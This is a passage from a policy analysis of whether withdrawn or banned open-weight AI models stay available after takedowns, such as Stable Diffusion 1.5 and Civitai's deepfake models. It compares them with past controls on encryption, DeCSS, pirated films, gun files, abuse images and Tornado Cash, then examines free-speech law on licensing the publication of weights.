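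In December 2023, the Stanford researcher David Thiel reported that LAION, an image collection used to train Stable Diffusion, contained images of child sexual abuse. LAION's maintainers released a cleaned-up version in August 2024. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce such images. Stanford had identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Runway removed that version from Hugging Face on August 29, calling the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining.

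A copy was back on Hugging Face by September 7, nine days after the removal. That is the last-updated date on the page *SD v1.5*, which belongs to an account with one member, so the copy may have gone up sooner. In November 2025 the page showed 2.36 million downloads. It did not give the period, but Hugging Face's counts normally cover the past month.

That figure counts requests for files, not people, so one program that fetches the model every time it starts can account for thousands. There is also no comparable figure from before August 2024, so download counts can't show whether use fell. But the model was clearly still in heavy use more than a year after its maker withdrew it.

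After the removal, many programs that contained the model's old address stopped working until someone replaced it, which could take only minutes for a person who knew where to ask. In 2025, a user called aki0327 reported in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404* that they could not download the model to train it further. Another user replied with the name of a repository that held the same content.

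Other copies also lasted. DeepInfra, an inference host, still listed the model in September 2025. *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archival copy uploaded by ZXC172, was online in July 2026, although ZXC172 described the model as several major generations out of date.

Runway had no obvious way to stop people from redistributing the model, because its copyright licence allowed them to. Hugging Face had no legal order to enforce either. If a law had banned the model, the main replacement would have been easy to find, because it was on the best-known hub under almost the same name as the original, and users recommended it in public. There were many copies, but ordinary users seem to have mostly used that one, and the hub could have deleted it as easily as Runway deleted its own.

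### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai's ban in May 2025 affected thousands of models at once. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a University of Oxford study, identified almost 35,000 models for making deepfakes, or fake images of real people, most of them hosted on Civitai. Users had downloaded the models just under 15 million times since November 2022. Judging by their descriptions, many were meant for making sexual images without the subject's consent. The hubs' terms appeared to forbid such content, but the researchers found loopholes and weak enforcement.

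*Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) reports that the site announced the ban on Friday, May 23, and attributed it partly to new laws in the United States and Europe. Payment processors had also been pressing the site to change its rules. Because it depends on card payments, it could hardly refuse them, and their pressure worked quickly after years of criticism had not led to a ban.

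However, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai gave the original uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed their models under the ban. Users had begun to organise an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when Civitai first indicated that its rules would change, and they sped up after the announcement. By mid-July they had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face.

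Saving the removed models was not difficult, since many models of this kind are adapters. At 200 megabytes each, 5,000 adapters would take up one terabyte, less than a single copy of Kimi K3.

The warning was fair to uploaders, some of whom may have had no other copy of their work, but it also let everyone else know what to save and by when. A statute would normally give people more time to save copies, as Senator Hawley's proposed import ban would have.

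Judging by the two figures, about one in seven of the models seem to have reappeared on Hugging Face. This is a rough estimate, because the Oxford researchers counted separate versions of models and included other sites, and the journalists may have missed some copies. Even so, most of the collection seems not to have moved to Hugging Face, the largest hub, in the first two months. The rest may still exist, since the Oxford researchers note that many people who misuse these models keep them on their own machines or share them privately. But newcomers looking for a model of a particular person had fewer public options in July 2025 than in April, which is the best evidence in any of the four cases that a removal reduced access.

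Pressure from payment companies also affects only the company they press. Hugging Face did not have to adopt Civitai's ban, and its own moderation had been uneven. 404 Media had earlier found that it removed models imitating the singing voice of Xi Jinping but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. A week after the report on the re-uploads, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* pointed out that some of the company's executives had publicly called such pornography a "massively harmful practice". It is unclear whether Hugging Face then removed the models. A law that applied to every hub would at least have required it to remove them.

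### Copies and users

These cases are good evidence that a determined person can still get a withdrawn model, but not of how many people do. Measuring that properly would mean comparing downloads from all known sources in the months before and after a removal, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Hugging Face and Civitai probably hold most of the records needed.

The known cases probably also make survival look more common than it is, because journalists write about removed models when they come back. If a model with a hundred users disappeared for good, few people would notice, and nobody would have a reason to report it.

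All the models in these cases are small by the standards of 2026. The largest LLaMA has 65 billion weights and takes up about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes up about 4 gigabytes. Volunteers could keep either on an ordinary home disk. K3's download is twelve times the size of the largest LLaMA, so copies of it might not last as well.

The lack of a criminal ban matters most. After Runway and Civitai took models down, Hugging Face openly hosted copies because nothing obliged it to look for them. A penalty for every download, like the one Apple and Google faced under the TikTok statute, would have given it a strong reason to search. Users would then have had to find the models on foreign hubs or torrent networks. Nobody knows how many would have tried, because in both cases a familiar website still offered a copy.

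### Torrent indexes for models

In August 2026, talk that Nvidia might buy Hugging Face drew attention to websites that list models available by torrent. 0dev's *Torrenting and P2P networks emerge as legal, decentralized alternatives*, a short item on a small news site, named two of them, HuggingBay and Llama Garden. There seem to be no reliable figures on their size.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*, Delangue approached Nvidia about the sale. Nvidia promised to leave the hub open, but in November bloggers were urging people to download their favourite models while they could, Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* reports. One advised saving compressed versions to fit more models on a disk, and keeping even models too large to run on the owner's current computer. Delangue replied, "We're not going anywhere!"

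In *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, an index called Pirate Face advertised more than 669,000 "eligible" models on September 20, 2026. That was over a fifth of the number on Hugging Face. "Eligible" seems to mean models under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which would leave out K3. Not all of the eligible models were necessarily being shared.

The number of seeders is a better guide. A seeder is a computer that holds a complete copy of a file and offers it to others. The site's front page listed nine popular models that day. Eight had between one and nine seeders, and the ninth showed none. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 765 gigabytes, had one, while a 91-megabyte model had seven. An illustration lower on the page showed a model with 1,240 seeders.

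These figures come from one day on one site and do not count people who have a copy but are not sharing it. Still, a torrent with a single seeder depends on one computer, which may belong to the people who run the index.

For now, Hugging Face makes up for Pirate Face's lack of seeders, because torrent clients can also download each file directly from the hub. Pirate Face also checks every download against the hash that Hugging Face published, and it accepts only models that are already on Hugging Face. A law that made Hugging Face refuse unapproved models before publishing them would therefore keep them out of Pirate Face too, unless Pirate Face's operators carry out their plan to let developers publish there directly.

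## How did controls on other digital files fare?

The takedowns of AI models cannot show how much a criminal ban would reduce use. But governments and companies have tried for more than thirty years to restrict other files that spread by copying, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Encryption software

In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption software as a munition. Anyone could use it inside the United States, but exporting it required a government licence. In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Other people posted it online, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

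US export controls on encryption software did not cover printed books. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a textbook containing encryption code, but refused to let him export the same code on a floppy disk. MIT Press published the code of the encryption program PGP as a book in 1995. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them. This would be impractical for Kimi K3, whose weights would fill more than 500 million pages at 3,000 characters each.

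Companies were easier to control. Netscape made two versions of its web browser, one with strong 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 computers. Many Americans also ended up with the weak version, because downloading the strong one took extra steps. The rule therefore weakened the encryption ordinary people used, though anyone who cared about encryption could get PGP.

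Other countries never fully matched the American controls on encryption. In 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, agreed to common limits on encryption products but exempted software in the public domain. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained of losing sales to foreign rivals, and opponents challenged the American rules in court on free-speech grounds.

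In January 2000 the Commerce Department largely gave up controlling encryption exports. It let anyone post encryption source code online after notifying the government by email, and let companies export most retail products after a single review. China's proposed automatic licences for open-weight models are similar, since the government would learn about each release but would rarely stop one.

Like open-weight models, encryption has many honest users and foreign suppliers. But anyone with PGP's source code could fix it, improve it and publish a successor. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) compares open models with open-source software and finds that outsiders can fine-tune published weights but cannot rebuild the model without its training data. It notes that nobody outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3.

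A banned model would fall behind newer ones unless a laboratory somewhere published a better replacement. Only a few countries have laboratories that can train the largest models, whereas programmers almost anywhere could write encryption software. An agreement among a few governments could therefore restrict weights more effectively than it did encryption.

### DeCSS

Film studios scrambled DVDs so that only approved players could show them. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, released DeCSS, a program that removed the scrambling. One honest use was watching a purchased disc on a Linux computer, which had no approved player.

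The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids distributing such tools but does not make it a crime to have one. Eight studios sued the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, which had posted DeCSS on its website. A New York court ordered him to remove the program and his links to other copies. An appeals court rejected his free-speech defence and upheld the order in 2001. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen in 2003.

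Supporters had meanwhile printed the code on T-shirts, rewritten it as a haiku and encoded it in a prime number. One programmer reduced the unscrambling method to 434 bytes. The French project VideoLAN has long distributed a library, libdvdcss, that does the same job.

Courts had more effect on companies that sold copying software. 321 Studios, whose best-known product copied DVDs, closed in 2004 after losing in court, and RealNetworks gave up a similar product after a 2009 injunction. Most versions of Linux leave libdvdcss, a library that decrypts DVDs, out of the standard installation. People can still find copying tools, but mainstream companies do not sell them. Nobody seems to have measured how many people the extra trouble deterred.

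DeCSS is a poor guide to large models because it was only 434 bytes, short enough for anyone to retype from a T-shirt. It is a better guide to adapters. A 200-megabyte adapter is about 460,000 times the size of DeCSS, but people can easily send one through a chat service.

### Pirated films and music

Copyright owners have tried suing users, closing sites and blocking them, and economists have studied all three.

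Between 2003 and 2008 the American recording industry sued about 35,000 people for sharing music. Surveys by the Pew Internet Project found that the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% by the end of that year. The lawsuits may have made some people afraid to admit downloading, so the true fall was probably smaller.

Sweden's experience is better evidence because researchers could measure traffic and sales instead of relying on people's answers. From April 2009, a new law let copyright owners ask a court to make internet providers identify customers who shared files. *Piracy and Music Sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with neighbouring countries before and after the change. Internet traffic fell by 16%, physical music sales rose by 27%, and digital music sales rose by 48%. The effects mostly disappeared after six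 months, probably because few people faced any consequences.

Studies of site closures disagree. In January 2012 American authorities shut down Megaupload, one of the world's largest file-hosting sites. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) examined two film studios' digital sales and rentals in 12 countries. Revenue rose more where Megaupload had been more popular, and the paper estimates that the closure raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5% to 8.5% over the next 18 weeks. *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues* (Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, 2017) found that the closure raised cinema takings only for the most widely shown films.

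In June 2011 German police closed kino.to, then a leading site for streaming pirated films. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018), in *Catch Me If You Can*, used records of individuals' browsing to study the effects. Piracy fell only briefly, as new sites appeared and users moved to them. Afterwards no single site dominated the market, which would have made another raid less effective.

Three rounds of blocking piracy websites in Britain suggest why some efforts work better than others. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2020) compared people who had used the blocked sites with people who had not.

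| Year | Sites that courts ordered internet providers to block | Effect on people who had used them |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | The Pirate Bay | No increase in legal viewing; more visits to other pirate sites and to services that hide a user's location |
| 2013 | 19 sites | More use of legal subscription services |
| 2014 | 53 sites | 7–12% more use of legal subscription services |

In an earlier paper on the 2014 blocks, the same researchers estimated that visits to the blocked sites fell by 90% and that affected users' total piracy fell by 22%. The second figure is smaller partly because those users also visited sites that stayed open. A determined user could get around the blocks in a few minutes, but blocking made piracy a little harder than paying for a subscription.

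An order that covered only Hugging Face would resemble the 2012 Pirate Bay block, after which users went to other sites. Users likewise moved thousands of models of real people to Hugging Face after Civitai banned them. The 2014 result suggests that a rule covering most hubs, hosts and torrent indexes at once would work noticeably better, especially if an approved model of similar quality were easy to get.

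The largest models are harder to share than films because their files are much bigger, which helps regulators. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, a four-gigabyte film takes about five minutes to download and K3 takes about 35 hours. Anyone sharing K3 also needs enough storage for nearly 400 such films. A compressed model with 27 billion weights takes about 18 minutes to download, so small models could circulate almost as easily as films do.

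### Files for printing guns

In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then ordered the group's founder, Cody Wilson, to take them down while it decided whether he needed an export licence. He complied, but copies were already on The Pirate Bay.

Wilson sued, and in 2018 the government settled by agreeing to let him publish the files. Several states then sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release on July 31, the day before it was due. Since 2020 the Commerce Department has required a licence to post files that a machine can use directly to make a gun's frame or receiver, its main body, even if the files are already public. This rule is the closest American precedent for requiring a licence to publish weights, because it controls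 the act of posting a file online.

The rule has not made the files scarce. In 2020 a group of anonymous designers released the files for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun that people can make without buying regulated parts. Police have seized examples in several European countries, and fighters opposing Myanmar's military government have used it.

The files' effect on gun use is hard to determine. American police recovered about 1,600 suspected privately made guns in 2017 and more than 27,000 in 2023, according to the federal firearms bureau. But many came from kits of partly finished parts, and the totals don't count printed guns separately.

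A few places punish people for possessing digital gun blueprints. In 2015, New South Wales, in Australia, made it a crime to have them without authorisation, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Unlike people in Sydney, adults in most American states may make a gun at home for their own use, so they can have legitimate reasons to possess the files. Countries also disagree about open-weight models, but over which models are dangerous and whether openness is worth the risk.

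Someone who downloads gun files still needs a printer, some metal parts and ammunition, which many countries control strictly. A large model similarly needs accelerators, but anyone can rent them by the hour. Guns will always need ammunition, while each new generation of small models needs fewer accelerators.

### Child sexual abuse images

Almost every country agrees that sexual images of children should be illegal, and more than 170 have ratified a UN protocol against them. According to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a 1988 act made possession a crime in Britain, and a 1994 amendment extended the law to computer-made pictures that look like photographs. Britain could therefore prosecute people for realistic AI-generated images without a new law.

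Hosts find known images by comparing uploads with a database of hashes. Ordinary hashes fail if someone resizes a picture, so companies use a kind designed to tolerate small changes. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed the best-known version, PhotoDNA, in 2009. It shrinks a picture to a standard size in greyscale, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes within each square. Two copies of one photograph then produce similar numbers even if one is slightly darker. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool uses the same principle to compare samples of a model's weights.

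Britain is extending the method. On November 16, 2026, DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* announced new codes that would require pornography sites to match uploads against the database and other platforms to do the same for terrorist material. Certain platforms must also report abuse content to the National Crime Agency, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*.

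Police also arrest people who have the images. UA.News' *Britain bans possession of some extreme pornography*, citing the Guardian, reports about 1,000 arrests a month in England and Wales for online child sexual offences. Even so, a police commander in the same report wanted officers to focus on distributors, to stop the material at its source.

Child sexual abuse images are still widely available. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds them and gets them removed, confirmed 311,610 reports in 2025, 7% more than the year before, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026). Better searching may account for some of the rise, so the images have not necessarily become more common, but criminal penalties, international agreement and automatic matching together have not eliminated them.

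Offenders now also make new images with AI. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Matching files against a database of known images cannot detect newly generated ones, which is one reason Britain decided to act against the models too.

### Models made for abuse

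Offenders take ordinary open-weight image models and train them further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. Some sell the results. The government's factsheet describes a webpage, found by the IWF, linking to models that imitated 128 named victims.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating such images. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so the definition covers weights and adapters of any size. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. An online host commits no offence if it did not know what a user had stored and removes it promptly on finding out.

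The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model for. A general image model does not meet the definition just because it could be misused, and according to the factsheet, the offence will not criminalise AI developers. This protects the many people who use the same base models for legitimate work, but it also leaves those models available for offenders to adapt.

A defendant can avoid conviction by proving they had no reason to suspect what the file was. That is reasonable for a model that few people would have by accident. But a licensing law that copied this defence would put the burden of proof on any hobbyist who had a fine-tuned model with no record of which model it was based on.

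The offence did not take effect when the act became law on April 29, 2026. Only some of the act's provisions started on June 29, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In late August the official text still marked the model offence as not yet in force, and it is unclear whether ministers started it before December, so there are no reliable results to compare with the AI takedowns.

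Police would probably find most of these models while looking for something else. The act also lets border officers make travellers unlock their devices if officers reasonably suspect the devices contain abuse images. The scan takes about 15 seconds and detects only files already in a police database. It would miss new models and photographs, but a match with a known image could lead to a full search that finds them. If cases arise this way, the offence will mainly add charges against people whom police already suspect.

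Researchers could also commit the offence by having such a model for testing. The act therefore lets ministers authorise people to test models, and *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. A licensing rule that banned possession would need a similar exception for safety researchers.

Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The text quoted in Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but does not mention possession. The ban applies to AI "systems", and the Act distinguishes a model from a complete system built around one, so a weights file alone on a hub may be outside the ban.

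Companies that break the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about apps that digitally undress people. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, and that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed their regulators. One day is too short to judge the ban, but enforcement will start slowly in countries without a regulator.

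American law is less settled, even on the images. In October 2026 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Anderegg* that the Constitution protects private possession at home of AI-generated abuse images that show no real person, according to *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026). The ruling does not concern models, but it suggests that a ban on possessing weights would be harder to defend in court in the United States than in Britain.

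### Tornado Cash

Sometimes nobody can obey an order to withdraw a program. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers maintain. It pools users' cryptocurrency so outsiders cannot easily trace who paid whom. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the power to change or delete its main programs.

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder more than $7 billion. GitHub removed the code and suspended the developers' accounts, but the programs kept running because every computer on the Ethereum network had a copy. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee et al., 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found an immediate and lasting drop in the volume of transactions and the variety of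 users, although the network still processed Tornado Cash payments.

Six Tornado Cash users sued with support from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. On November 26, 2024, a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The court reasoned that IEEPA, the sanctions statute, applies only to property, and that the unchangeable programs were not property because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

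Prosecutors had more success against the service's developers. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the two more serious charges.

The appeal ruling would help someone who downloaded a Chinese model if the Treasury sanctioned its developer. Weights under the MIT licence are close to what the court described, since the developer has given everyone permission to use them. The ruling fits K3 less well because Moonshot still claims rights against large hosts. The ruling limits only IEEPA. If Congress made it an offence to distribute unapproved weights, prosecutors would not have to show that anyone owned them.

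Tornado Cash also runs on other people's computers, whether or not they approve of it, for a small fee. No network runs K3 this way. A person or company has to supply the accelerators and pay for the electricity, and the authorities can look for them.

### Which comparison fits best

| File | Typical size | Equipment | Honest users | Agreement between countries | Possession a crime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
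| Encryption software | About a megabyte | Any computer | Businesses and anyone who wants privacy | Partial | Not in the United States |
| DeCSS | A few kilobytes | Computer with a DVD drive | Owners of DVDs | Split | No |
| Pirated films and music | Megabytes to gigabytes | Any computer or phone | Few, because legal copies exist | Broad on the law, uneven on enforcement | Generally no |
| Gun files | Megabytes | Printer, metal parts, ammunition | Hobbyists where home gun-making is legal | Little | In a few places |
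| Abuse images | Usually megabytes | Any computer or phone | None | Very broad | In most countries |
| Tornado Cash | Kilobytes | Internet connection and cryptocurrency | People who want financial privacy | Partial | No, but its use breached US sanctions until 2025 |
| Small open-weight model | About 13.5 gigabytes | One consumer graphics card | Students, hobbyists, businesses | Little | No, unless made for abuse |
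| Kimi K3 | 1.56 terabytes | About 20 data-centre accelerators | Businesses and researchers | Little | No |

Pirated films are the best comparison for a large general-purpose model after its release. Ordinary people get both from a few convenient websites, and volunteers can share both by torrent. In both cases, enforcers can target intermediaries, and a legal alternative gives people a reason to stop looking for unauthorized copies. The film piracy studies also measured what people did, which almost nobody has done for the other files.

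The comparison with film piracy understates how far controls could limit the use of K3, because anyone can play a film on a phone but few people can run a model of that size. It also overstates how much the controls would reduce harm. A film studio gains from every customer who gives up piracy, so a 22% fall is a success even if millions carry on. A regulator worried that a model could help someone make a biological weapon gains much less from the same fall, because the people who give up first are probably those with the least serious plans.

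Encryption controls are the better guide to what happens before a model is released, when a government must decide whether to keep refusing licences. American controls on encryption lasted while American companies had few foreign rivals, but became costly once customers could buy elsewhere. Chinese laboratories already publish models that American companies want, so if the United States alone refused licences, it would face the same pressure much sooner.

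Bans on abuse images are the most strictly enforced, but they are the wrong model for a general licensing rule. Hosts delete the images and police search for them because nobody has a legitimate reason to keep one. Airbnb, by contrast, has an ordinary business reason to run Qwen, an open-weight model. The comparison does fit models that offenders have adapted for abuse, since those have no legitimate users either.

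## Does free-speech law allow a licence to publish weights?

Academics brought two of the lawsuits against the American encryption controls, which required them to get a licence before posting code online. They relied on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. An American who wanted to publish model weights without a government licence would rely on it too.

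### Permission before speech

A prior restraint is an order or rule that stops people from speaking, rather than punishing them afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, even when the government cites national security. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart, who voted with the majority, would have required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

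A federal judge in Wisconsin found a danger of that kind in 1979 and barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order. An order against a laboratory would also become pointless if somebody leaked the weights.

A licensing rule that covers speech is a prior restraint, but courts allow some prior restraints. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a Baltimore cinema owner who showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction and set out the safeguards that a censorship law needs. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To block a film, the censor must go to court and prove that the film is not protected speech, and the court must rule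 promptly. Other decisions require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence simply because they dislike the applicant.

The Supreme Court later relaxed these demands for some licences. In a 1990 case about sex shops in Dallas, three justices concluded that the city did not have to start the lawsuit or carry the burden of proof. They reasoned that a shop cannot open without its licence and so has a strong incentive to sue, whereas a film distributor may give up on one film. A laboratory that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would have a similar incentive to sue, but a student who wanted to publish a fine-tuned version might give up, as the distributor might.

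In 2002 the Court also held that Chicago could require permits for large events in its parks without the *Freedman* safeguards, because the permit rules applied whatever the event was about. The city needed only standards clear enough for a court to check its decisions.

### Three cases about code

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The State Department refused him permission to publish the program's source code (the text that a programmer writes) or an academic paper describing it. He sued and won. The trial court held that source code was speech and suggested that object code (the form that a machine runs) was too.

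In 1999 a federal appeals court also ruled for Bernstein, but only on source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, explains that the judges compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, but the judges held that the code was still protected. They also found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, had no firm deadlines and offered no review in court.

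That ruling no longer has legal force. The appeals court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. According to Rozenshtein, the government settled before those judges could decide and let Bernstein post his work. Other courts have still widely cited the opinion's reasoning.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges sent the case back to the trial court without striking down the export rules, because the government had just changed them. They told the trial court to judge the government's interest in controlling the code partly by what the code could do.

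The third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), was the appeal over DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVDs. The judges accepted that DeCSS was partly speech but still upheld the order to remove it. They applied intermediate scrutiny, the test for rules that limit speech only as a side effect. A rule passes if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny, a much harder test to pass, applies to rules that target what people say. The government must show a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it, and it usually loses.

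These cases establish that code can be speech, and that the government may still regulate what the code does. Rozenshtein points out that people often reduce them to the slogan "code is speech", which goes further than the judges did.

The trial judge in the DeCSS case also rejected an argument that anybody sued over published weights would make. The defendants said that an order against them was futile because copies were all over the internet. He answered that accepting this would reward people for encouraging others to spread a forbidden file.

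### Weights as instructions

Scholars who think weights fall outside the First Amendment start with how people use them. Rozenshtein argues that programmers write source code partly so that other people can read it, while weights serve almost entirely to tell a machine what to do. A skilled engineer can understand a short program by reading it, but a model has billions of numbers, so people have to run it or analyse it with a computer to find out what it does.

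He argues that weights are not speech merely because people can learn something from them, drawing on the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Kerr's examples are that a padlock is the best way to explain how that padlock works, and that robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery. If an object became speech whenever it conveyed information about itself, everything would be speech.

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, argue that no human writes a model's weights. The Supreme Court treats conduct as expression when a person means to convey a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it. Publishing weights would normally meet neither condition. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise classify the distribution of weights as conduct, but allow that people may have a right to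 receive what a model writes.

### Weights as a collection of speech

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024), an essay by a practising lawyer, makes the opposing case. Paradis separates the algorithms, which are instructions, from the weights, which are the data they work on. He accepts that the government has fairly wide power over instructions. But he argues that a language model's weights encode a huge body of human writing, and that people decided which writing went in and how much each part counted.

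Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which a majority of the Supreme Court explained that a social-media company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts, even if it uses software to do so. He argues that if the training texts are speech and choosing among them is speech, turning the result into numbers should not remove the protection. He gives the example of two models, one trained only on Fox News transcripts and the other only on MSNBC transcripts, which would describe the world very differently. China's government audits training data because it knows that the choice of texts affects how a model describes the world.

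Paradis also has a good reply to the objection that nobody can read weights. The law protects the pits on a CD-ROM and the raw bytes of a photograph, which nobody can read either. It also protects instrumental music, which has no message that a listener could put into words.

The comparison with photographs is weak because software turns a photograph's bytes back into the one picture the photographer chose to publish, while weights can produce an unlimited number of texts that the developer didn't choose, many of them contradicting each other. Paradis concedes that language models compress their material far more than ordinary file formats and generally don't convey particular ideas, but he sees no rule in existing doctrine that makes these differences matter.

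*Moody* also concerned companies that show users a selection of posts, but someone who downloads Kimi K3 does not see the 15 trillion or more words and word fragments that Moonshot probably selected to train it. At least one member of the majority had doubts about extending the ruling. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it hands decisions to an AI system.

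Under current law, the case for treating weights as instructions is stronger, at least for a general-purpose model that a company publishes for people to run. Paradis's argument would be much stronger for a model built to express a point of view. It might protect the publisher of a model trained on one party's speeches, and it would certainly make it harder for a licensing authority to defend refusing approval because of a model's political opinions. Salib and his co-authors agree that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional.

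Henderson and Lemley's case against copyright in weights also counts against Paradis, because copyright and free-speech protection both depend on whether the finished weights reflect human choices.

### The rights of people who use models

Even if publishing weights is not speech, the people who want to use the model have rights of their own. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects what AI systems write, partly because Americans have a right to receive information from any source. The Supreme Court recognised such a right in 1965, when it struck down a law that required people to ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

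This right matters most for foreign models. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations acting outside the United States have no First Amendment rights, so a company like Moonshot has none when it acts abroad. An American who wanted Moonshot's model could still sue in their own name.

Rozenshtein accepts that a limit on weights could violate users' rights, just as a ban on selling a video game would, although the game's object code is not itself speech. He replies that most people use models through online services and don't need the weights. That answer works for a closed model, or for an open one that the developer also sells as a service, but not if the licensing rule also stops inference hosts from running the model, because Americans would then have no lawful way to use it. The government would have to argue that other models are good enough.

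He allows one more exception, when somebody publishes weights as a protest, for example against AI regulation. A court would then apply the First Amendment, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny. If it couldn't, anyone could escape a licensing rule by adding a political slogan to the upload.

### How an approval rule might fare

Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, examines what would happen to a law requiring developers to get approval before offering access to a model or publishing its weights. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours strict limits on advanced AI, supervised the project. The project's page describes the analysis as a starting point for later work.

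Mark considers the parts of a model separately. Training and inference code is probably protected speech, because engineers write, read and discuss it. Weights are closer to the object code that the appeals court in *Bernstein* left out of its ruling. The text a model produces is probably protected as the user's speech. Since a release involves more than weights, he expects a court to find that an approval law covers some protected speech, which would make the law a prior restraint. The law would then need clear standards, a prompt decision, court review and a burden of proof on the government.

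The law might avoid some of these if it were neutral about content, like the park permits. Mark sees a difficulty here, because safety tests mostly consist of reading what the model writes. If an authority refuses a licence because a model gave usable instructions for a biological weapon, it has based its decision on the content of a text, so a court might apply strict scrutiny.

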